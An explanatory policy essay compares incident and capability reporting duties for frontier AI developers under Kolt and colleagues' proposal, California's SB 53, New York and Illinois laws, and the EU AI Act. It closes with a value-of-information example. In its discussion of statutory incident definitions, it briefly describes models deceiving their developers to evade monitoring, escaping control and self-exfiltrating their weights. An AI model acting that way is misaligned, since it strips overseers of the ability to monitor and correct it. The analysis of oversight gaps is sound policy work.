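# How reporting safety-critical AI information could improve risk management and targeted regulation

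## The claim and the information gap behind it

Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know more about the dangers of those models than anyone else. Their staff run the safety tests, work with new models inside the company before any customer does, and read the logs when a safeguard fails. Governments, rival developers and the public see little of this unless the company discloses it. Yet outsiders write the rules and would bear much of the harm if a model helped someone cripple a hospital network or make a biological weapon.

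Regulators' lack of information becomes a public policy problem when companies' interests differ from the public's. If those interests matched, a government could leave many decisions to well-informed companies. In *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on how detailed AI regulation should be, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that frontier developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. Without that information, regulators cannot easily correct the developers' incentives.

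One remedy is reporting, which means passing safety-critical information to someone outside the team that holds it, whether a government body, another developer, an independent expert or the public. Information is safety-critical if it concerns a model's dangerous capabilities, failures, incidents or safeguards and bears on whether the model could cause severe harm.

### What advocates of reporting claim

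In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who receive safety-critical information could make better decisions about risk, and that policymakers who receive it could design more targeted and more robust regulation. Their case for reporting is the most useful one to measure later work against. The ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, and they presented the work at a conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2024.

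They give reporting three goals:

- **Awareness of risks.** Developers and officials need to know how models fail and which precautions fail with them, in enough detail to do something about it.
- **Better industry practice.** A developer that learns of a new capability or danger elsewhere can revise its own safety framework, the document in which it sets out which capabilities call for which precautions. It can also improve its emergency plans, its internal audits or its screening of customers.
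- **Visibility for regulators.** Officials who can see what developers are building can choose sensible objectives and get the resources to pursue them. On receiving a report of new cyber or biological capabilities, for instance, a government's national security experts could propose further tests.

A developer already has its own test results, so it learns nothing directly from sending them to a ministry. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to improve industry practice partly because developers can learn from what others report, and partly because of outside scrutiny. They argue that a less cautious company has a reason to invest more in safety if outside experts can check its safety claims, and that a duty to report test results could deter developers from speeding up at safety's expense. Some forms of reporting might provide only one of these benefits. A confidential exchange between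 companies might spread knowledge without putting pressure on anyone, while a public scorecard might put pressure on companies without teaching them anything.

Kolt and colleagues argue that reporting could improve risk management and regulation, based on reasoning about mechanisms and analogies with healthcare, finance and aviation. They do not measure the effect of a reporting scheme on AI developers. Their main example of the information gap is also weaker than it looks. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. But OpenAI had publicly described GPT-3, a prominent foundation model, before the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The drafters had access to this information but either did not grasp its importance or did not act on it. More reporting would give regulators access to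 more information, but would only sometimes help them understand it.

### What a better decision and a better rule would be

A developer's risk management consists of decisions on whether and how to train, test, use, release, restrict or withdraw a model. Suppose testers find that a new model can write working attack code against common software. The company can release the model to everyone, offer it only to screened customers, train it further to refuse such requests, or hold it back. If a rival has reported that criminals got past its customer screening, relying on screening looks worse, and the company may choose differently. The report has then improved the decision, provided that the rival's experience applies to the company too.

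A rule is targeted when its scope and duties fit the developers, models or activities where the risk lies. For example, the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Applying the higher threshold to every model would have missed small specialised models that could help a weapon-maker, while applying the lower one would have covered a great many ordinary models.

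A rule is robust if it keeps working when the technology changes or when companies adapt to the rule. A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective once developers can get the same capability from less computing power, because dangerous models then fall below it. The 2023 order addressed this by making its figures provisional and requiring the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. An official can only do that well with current information about what models of a given size can do, and developers hold most of it.

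According to Schuett and colleagues, specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. They advise starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards specific rules over time. Under either approach, the regulator needs to know what developers are doing.

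### Reporting and publishing

Publishing is one kind of reporting, in which the recipient is everybody, but people debating transparency in public often treat the two as the same. A developer that has found a way around its own model's safeguards may have good reason to tell a government agency and its competitors at once, and equally good reason to keep the method off the internet.

AI companies already drew this distinction in the *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) they made to the White House. In the second of the eight commitments, they agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of dangerous-capability tests, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Kolt and colleagues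 develop the same idea into differential disclosure, which means giving recipients different parts of the information according to need and trust. For example, an incident report sent to other developers would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data.

What a report covers also matters. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached a safety limit. A capability report describes what a model could do, such as help to synthesise a pathogen, and can arrive before anyone has come to harm. A safeguard report describes how the developer monitors use and controls access to the model, and where those procedures failed or were never adopted. An official who receives only incident reports learns about dangers after they have materialised, which is a poor way to learn about rare and severe ones. An official who receives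 capability reports without safeguard reports can learn how dangerous a model would be if misused, but not how easily a malicious user could get access to it.

### Public databases of AI harms

The earliest organised efforts dealt with incidents. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), several initiatives have catalogued harms from AI systems since 2018, mainly using news and trade media. One of the most prominent is the AI Incident Database. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), its founder, McGregor, took aviation as his model. He argued that mature industries collect their failures and learn from them, whereas AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no collective memory of them.

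The AI Incident Database grew from just over 1,000 reports in 2020 to more than 3,300 by the time its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). These reports are typically news articles, and several often describe one event. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found 874 incidents in a copy of the whole database downloaded on 13 January 2025.

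Kolt and colleagues object that such databases cover only tangible harms from deployed systems and leave out anticipated risks, vulnerabilities and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). They slightly overstate the point about near misses, because the database does accept near-harms. Their broader objection holds, because an outside editor can catalogue only what has become visible outside the company.

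*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that determine which events reach an incident database: harm has to occur and be detectable; someone has to recognise it as an AI failure; a record has to exist and survive; the record has to reach a person who reports it; the database has to pick up the report; and the event has to fit the database's definitions. The losses multiply, so if 70% of events passed each filter (an invented figure), fewer than one in eight would reach the database. Those that do are not a representative sample. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user spreads on social media and gets in easily, while a model's breach of a safety limit during a company's internal test may be recorded only on that company's servers.

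Later research has not removed the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, lists reliance on media coverage as a limitation of its data, which over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Such counts are therefore weak evidence about which developer is safest. A company may appear often because its systems fail often, or because millions of people and many journalists watch it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that volunteers still do most of the monitoring, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that formal reporting duties are uneven across jurisdictions.

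### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a set of voluntary commitments, which distinguish sharing information from publishing it. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. In the July 2023 text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore release its strongest model yet without those promises applying to it. The September text instead used the company's own best model as the threshold.

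The commitments had some early effect on information sharing between companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Oxford research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. It adds that White House backing might ease fears that competition law forbids such cooperation. However, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

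Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do some of that checking from outside. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need to copy them to steal it. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

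A zero in these figures means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. As they acknowledge, only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company might keep quiet about its security to protect it. A company that scored zero could have done nothing, or done everything in private. Two years after the first signatures, outsiders could not tell which, and no one had set up a confidential channel through which a trusted body could find out.

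### The executive order and its revocation

Instead of relying on promises, the October 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models, or showed an intent to, to give the federal government information on a continuing basis. They had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

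Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer. This requirement gave the government a way to find out who could train a reportable model, even if a developer did not report.

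How well this would have worked remains largely unknown. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order left open what the reports should contain and in what form. Schuett and colleagues, writing in 2024, described the covered systems as more advanced than any then in existence. Companies still had to report planned training, but officials had little time to show how they would use the information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The White House's revocation text, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it among dozens of others on subjects from climate to border policy and does not assess the reporting duty. The episode is evidence that a reporting scheme based on one president's order can end with the next president, but it provides little evidence on whether the reports were useful.

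The voluntary commitments survived the revocation. Legislatures in Europe and some American states have since imposed other duties, and a 2026 federal order expanded voluntary oversight without requiring government clearance before release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

### From information to action

A report can reduce risk only if someone has the relevant information and reports it, and the recipients understand it and act on it. If any of these steps fails, the danger is unchanged. The example of the model that can write attack code illustrates how each step might fail.

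The company first has to find out what its model can do, which isn't guaranteed. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The company then has to report what it found completely and accurately, even though doing so may expose it to lawsuits, bad publicity or the attention of competitors.

The recipient has to understand the information it receives. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an incident report should contain enough to establish causes or simply flag an event for investigation. A short flag can arrive quickly, but somebody must then have the skill and access to investigate. Finally, the recipient needs the power and the will to respond. An agency might understand that a model writes working attack code and still be unable to demand further tests or delay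 the release. The decision would then stay with the company, which already knew about the problem.

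## What is reported, to whom and when

Kolt and colleagues sort the information a developer could report into three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers current and planned training runs, the data and computing power they use, and expected uses of the models. The second, risks and harms, covers test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third, mitigations, covers safeguards built into a model and the developer's own precautions, such as staff screening.

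Only governments would receive development and deployment information, because a competitor could learn what to copy from a description of the next training run. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials still need this information, and compare them to aviation regulators, who may inspect new aircraft technology extensively. Information on risks, harms and mitigations would go to governments, other developers and independent experts.

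The cybersecurity appendix includes incidents in which someone used a model to access a network without permission. A government that receives such a report can warn the owners of similar networks. Another developer can search its own logs for the same pattern of use. An independent expert can judge whether the model did something new or only sped up a known attack.

Biological information is harder to classify. In the biosecurity appendix, a test result showing that a model can instruct someone how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen counts as a risk and goes to all three recipients. An evaluation of the model's general biological skills, including experimental design and standard laboratory procedures, counts as development information and goes only to government. A test of how well the model coaches a beginner through a laboratory procedure fits both categories. Kolt and colleagues admit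 that the categories overlap and decline to draw a precise line. The developer would classify each item first, and it has a commercial reason to label doubtful items as development information, which keeps them from rivals. There is also a safety reason to share detailed pathogen results with fewer companies, since each additional company that holds them could leak them.

### Adjusting a report to its reader

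Kolt and colleagues suggest that differential disclosure could also mean removing the company's name from reports to other developers and outside experts, while a government body with good security would receive the named version. They concede that the tests themselves may still reveal the company. A developer could send evidence of a dangerous capability to only some government agencies, for instance to a biosecurity agency alone. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any.

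Kolt and colleagues want a government body that receives reports to be able to keep secrets, to understand the technical content, to have the money and legal authority to respond, and to be independent enough to act impartially. Independent experts would advise officials on what to ask for, and would need to be good at spotting how someone might exploit a system.

Kolt and colleagues raise questions about when reports should be due but leave them open, and legislators have since had to choose. A report could be due a fixed number of days before or after release, or whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, which is harder to define. Governments and competitors might receive it at different times.

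### What California requires developers to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

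Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
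- evade the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes many risks. For example, if criminals used a model as an assistant to attack a hospital network, people would be directing the attack throughout. On a plain reading, the risk of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk, however many patients die, unless the model also escapes someone's control.

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, decide on precautions, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must comply with the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

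Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller company's report contains little more than contact details, the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

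California therefore mainly requires developers to publish capability information. State officials learn the results of a company's dangerous-capability tests from a summary on its website, possibly on the day of release, when it is too late to suggest another test. Unlike the revoked federal order of 2023, SB 53 also does not require developers to report planned training runs. It leaves out most of the information that Kolt and colleagues would reserve for governments.

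### Confidential reports on internal use

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party for use. A company can therefore run a powerful model internally for months without having to publish any report on it. During that time the model may write the company's code or work on its security systems.

SB 53 partly closes this gap with a confidential channel. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They may follow a different reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know.

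The word "any" limits the duty to assessments the developer has made, and the duty sets no requirement for how often the developer must make them or how thorough they must be. The developer's published framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and the developer must follow that framework, so it can't promise assessments and then skip them. However, the developer writes the commitments in the framework itself.

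### Events that count as incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and defines four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, or alters or removes them, in a way that "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
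- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens inside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The first three apply only after harm has happened. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the thieves can now run the model without its safeguards. If a model escapes its developer's control, copies itself to outside computers and is shut down before it injures anyone, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

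Deception of the developer is thus the only trigger that can cover an event without harm, and it comes with many conditions. A model that breaks into another company's systems in full view of its developer's monitoring has not deceived its developer, so this trigger does not apply. Even when a model does deceive its developer, the company has to decide whether the deception "materially" raised the risk of catastrophe, and has reasons to decide that it did not.

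The statute covers near misses least well. A customer might get past a model's safeguards and obtain workable instructions for a pathogen, but be arrested before he buys any equipment. The developer would owe the state no incident report, because no one was harmed, the weights are secure, nobody lost control of the model, and the model deceived no one. Kolt and colleagues would want a report, since they list "harms that did not materialize" alongside incidents that caused death or damage. The AI Incident Database also accepts near-harms.

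The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly in SB 53's whistleblower chapter than in its chapter on company reports. The whistleblower definition includes weight theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property" and covers all foundation models, including those below the 10²⁶ threshold. A theft that cost a hospital millions of dollars but injured no one could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the chapter on company reports.

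The definition of a critical safety incident also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. According to SB 53's findings, incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a new capability usually shows up first in a test, before it has harmed anyone, and the definition doesn't cover test results.

One argument for the narrow wording is that it limits the number of reports. Frontier models constantly behave in odd and unwanted ways, and an office that received a report of every jailbreak and misbehaving agent would struggle to find the few that matter. A duty based on bodily injury is also easier to enforce, because injury is easier to establish than danger. But weight theft and loss of control are rare and serious enough that the office could probably read every report of them, whether or not anyone was injured.

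### From the developer to the state

As enacted, California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's reporting form covers only four points: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers may amend a report when they learn more but don't have to. Kolt and colleagues had in mind fuller records that would also cover the people involved, the causes and the response. California's reports give notice of an incident, but anyone who wants to know why it happened must investigate.

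Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

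The section does not provide for sharing this information with other developers or independent experts, two of the three recipients Kolt and colleagues proposed for it. The closest it comes is an anonymised, aggregated summary that the office must send to the Legislature and the Governor each year from 1 January 2027. Such a summary might show that thefts of model weights are rising, but it is unlikely to help an engineer at a rival company fix the flaw the thieves used.

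The law firm Skadden's briefing *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General can seek in court. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty section, the California Legislature's *§ 22757.15* (2025), opens by addressing large frontier developers, although the duty to report incidents applies to smaller ones too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on the press, tip-offs and the Attorney General's suspicions.

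### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, in the New York Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026), repeat California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, so they have the same gaps. A company must therefore report largely the same incidents in both states.

New York's deadline is much shorter. Under the New York Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, but in New York a developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries.

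The reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office may share them with other government bodies, and from 2028 it must produce a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

The New York and California laws differ slightly in scope. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's drafters intended their law to apply outside the state as well. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement identifying themselves before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York.

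Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. The incident definition is again the same, and the 72 hours run from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must report directly to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can sue them. Incident reporting starts on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later.

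The three states have assigned these reports to two emergency agencies and a financial regulator. Emergency agencies are used to handling urgent warnings, and financial regulators are used to handling confidential information about companies, so each has one of the qualities Kolt and colleagues ask for. It is less clear whether any of them can interpret a report of a deceptive model, because that takes people who understand how developers train and test these systems.

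The incident-reporting sections also give these offices little to do with a report beyond reviewing it, passing it on and summarising it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much stronger system, in which developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then demand access to the model and internal documents to find the cause, and could order every relevant developer, not just the one that reported the incident, to fix the weakness.

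### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Kolt and colleagues (2024) mentioned only the duty for high-risk AI systems, now in Article 73, which covers products such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The company that provides the product must report to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days, but within ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A frontier developer whose model is built into such a product is not necessarily the one that has to report.

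Article 55, the one aimed at frontier developers, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

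The Act's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's in some ways. It covers events that lead directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't require fifty victims, a billion dollars in damage or the absence of human oversight, so a fatal attack on a hospital by criminals using an AI assistant could count. Like California's definition, though, it only covers events that have already led to harm.

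The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They commit to sending a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Until the incident is resolved, they send updates at least every four weeks. They send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

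The five-day category is the biggest improvement on the American laws. It includes theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. Near misses still have no deadline of their own. Signatories include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, so the AI Office may never learn of one that leads to nothing worse.

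The Code also takes the opposite approach to California's on capability information. By the time a signatory puts a new model on the European market, it normally sends the AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks, its safeguards and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. It publishes a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. This is close to the differential disclosure that Kolt and colleagues describe, except that other developers do not receive the detailed report.

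| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Injury from weight theft or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
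| California, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential |
| California, new models | Release of a new or substantially modified model | At or before release | Everyone | Public, with redactions |
| New York, incidents (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
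| Illinois, incidents (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU, general-purpose models, incidents (Article 55 and Code) | Serious harm; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Mostly confidential |
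| EU, general-purpose models, new models (Code) | Placing a model on the market | Normally by that date | AI Office | Summary, where needed |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Serious harm linked to the system | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Mostly confidential |

### How settled the state laws are

New York's legislators lowered the maximum penalties in their law before it took effect. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets the limits at $1 million and $3 million, and only large developers face them. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill contained the same limits. In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose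 model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

The White House has tried to hold back state AI laws altogether through an executive order that, according to IAPP, relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Such an order puts pressure on states but does not repeal their statutes, which only a court or Congress could override. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois passed its act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

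All three states have also prepared for a federal reporting scheme. Each can let developers comply by following federal rules on incident reports if those rules are at least roughly as strict as its own. For Illinois, the federal rules must also require independent audits. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not. A federal scheme could therefore end duplicate reporting but leave California's office without the reports it was set up to review.

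The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's office has more freedom, because the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including what companies must report after an incident and whether they must send it their frameworks. The office could use that power to ask for the causes of incidents, which the short incident form leaves out.

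## When a report changes a decision

A regulator that can ask companies for more information, as New York's can, needs some way to judge what is worth asking for. Decision theory offers a measure called the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because the decision-maker learned something first. Stanford University's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states the consequence: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." An official may understand AI much better after reading an incident report, but if she would have taken the same steps anyway, the report did not improve her decision.

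### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either release it now or delay to build another safeguard. Delaying would cost $4 million (all figures here are invented). The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that lets users get dangerous help from it. If it does, releasing now would cause $50 million in harm, all of which the safeguard would prevent.

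Releasing now has an expected loss of 5% of 50, or 2.5. That is less than 4, so the developer should release. Releasing remains the better choice as long as the chance of a flaw is below 8%, because 8% of 50 is 4.

Now suppose a rival with a similar model may report a flaw of this kind. If the developer's own model has the flaw, the chance of a report is 60%. If it doesn't, the chance is still 10%, because the flaw may exist only in the rival's model.

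Across 1,000 such decisions, the flaw exists in 50, and a report arrives in 30 of those. A report also arrives in 95 of the 950 decisions without the flaw. Reports therefore arrive 125 times, and the flaw exists in 30 of those cases, or 24%. At 24%, releasing has an expected loss of 12, so a developer that receives a report should delay. In the 875 cases without a report, the chance of a flaw drops to 2.3%, and the developer should release.

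The 125 delays cause a total loss of 500, and the 20 flaws that no report revealed cause a loss of 1,000. The combined loss is 1,500 over 1,000 decisions, or 1.5 per decision, down from 2.5, so the report is worth 1.0 per decision. About three in four reports are false alarms, but the needless delays cause much less loss than the other delays prevent.

A developer with perfect knowledge would delay only in the 50 cases where the flaw exists, which would bring the average cost to 0.2. Information about this flaw can therefore be worth at most 2.3 for this decision.

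The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Chance of a flaw once a report arrives | Developer's choice | Expected cost | Gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting | 5% (no report) | Release | 2.5 | None |
| Original report | 24% | Delay | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Vague report (15% likely with the flaw, 10% without) | 7.3% | Release | 2.5 | 0 |
| Original report, but after release | 24% | Already made | 2.5 | 0 |
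| Twice as many false alarms (60% and 20%) | 13.6% | Delay | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Rival withholds half of its reports at random | 24% | Delay | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Developer would bear only a quarter of the harm | 24% | Release | 2.5 | 0 |

Nobody at a real company knows these probabilities so exactly. *Information Systems in Management Science* defines the value of information as the difference between the outcomes with and without it, and says that applying this definition to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible. The example is more useful for working out what a report needs than for estimating its value.

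### Six conditions for a useful report

To change a decision, a report must be relevant, timely, accurate and complete. Its recipient must be able to understand it and must have the power and motive to act on it.

A report is relevant if it is strong enough evidence to change the decision. In the example, it has to be at least 1.65 times as likely to arrive when the flaw exists as when it doesn't. That ratio is 6 for the original report but only 1.5 for the vague one. The vague report raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 7.3%, which is still below the 8% threshold, so the developer releases as before. A notice that a rival "found a jailbreak" might also leave the decision unchanged if it doesn't describe the method or the type of model.

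A report's relevance also depends on what the reader already believes. A developer that put the chance of a flaw at 1% would raise its estimate only to 5.7% after the original report, and would still release. One that started at 20% would delay with or without the report. The report therefore has no value to either developer, though it is worth 1.0 to one that started at 5%.

Some warnings give people no reason to choose one action over another. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a book on when compulsory public disclosure works, describes the colour-coded ranking of terrorist threats that the Bush administration introduced in 2002. When officials raised the threat level, millions of Americans were unsure what to do, and many people and organisations eventually ignored the ranking.

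A report is timely if it arrives while the decision is still open. A report that arrives after a model's release can't change the decision to release it. It may help the developer decide whether to patch or withdraw the model, but a company that has published its model weights can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

An early, rough answer can be worth more than a late, precise one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two imaginary safety tests for an imaginary chemical in a population of 350 million. The quick test takes one year and costs $5,000, while the thorough one takes five years, costs $5 million and leaves much less doubt. In this case, the regulator cuts people's exposure only once it is confident that the risk exceeds a fixed target.

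If both tests gave results immediately, the thorough test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. But harm continues while the regulator waits. After Hagiwara and colleagues subtract the cost of this delay, the quick test is worth $28.9 billion and the thorough one $23.1 billion. However, when the regulator started out knowing more about how toxic the chemical was, the thorough test was worth more despite the wait.

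The analysis also included a regulator that weighs costs against benefits and can act on what it already knows. When that regulator knew little at the start, waiting five years for the thorough test was about $2.3 billion worse than not testing at all, so demanding more evidence can delay a decision at great cost.

Decisions that depend on small differences require more precise information. In the invented examples of *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, making a test five times faster or cheaper could matter more to the choice of test than reducing its uncertainty by the same factor. Precision became about as important as speed and cost when regulators had to distinguish small differences in risk.

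The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has applied this method to its own work. *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) compares a faster kind of chemical assessment with traditional testing. In its slides on the case study, EPA (2023) reports that the faster assessment was preferred most often under the scenarios and assumptions considered. The agency was judging its own product, and other assumptions could favour traditional testing. Still, the exercise shows that a regulator can compare the value of timeliness and certainty on the same scale.

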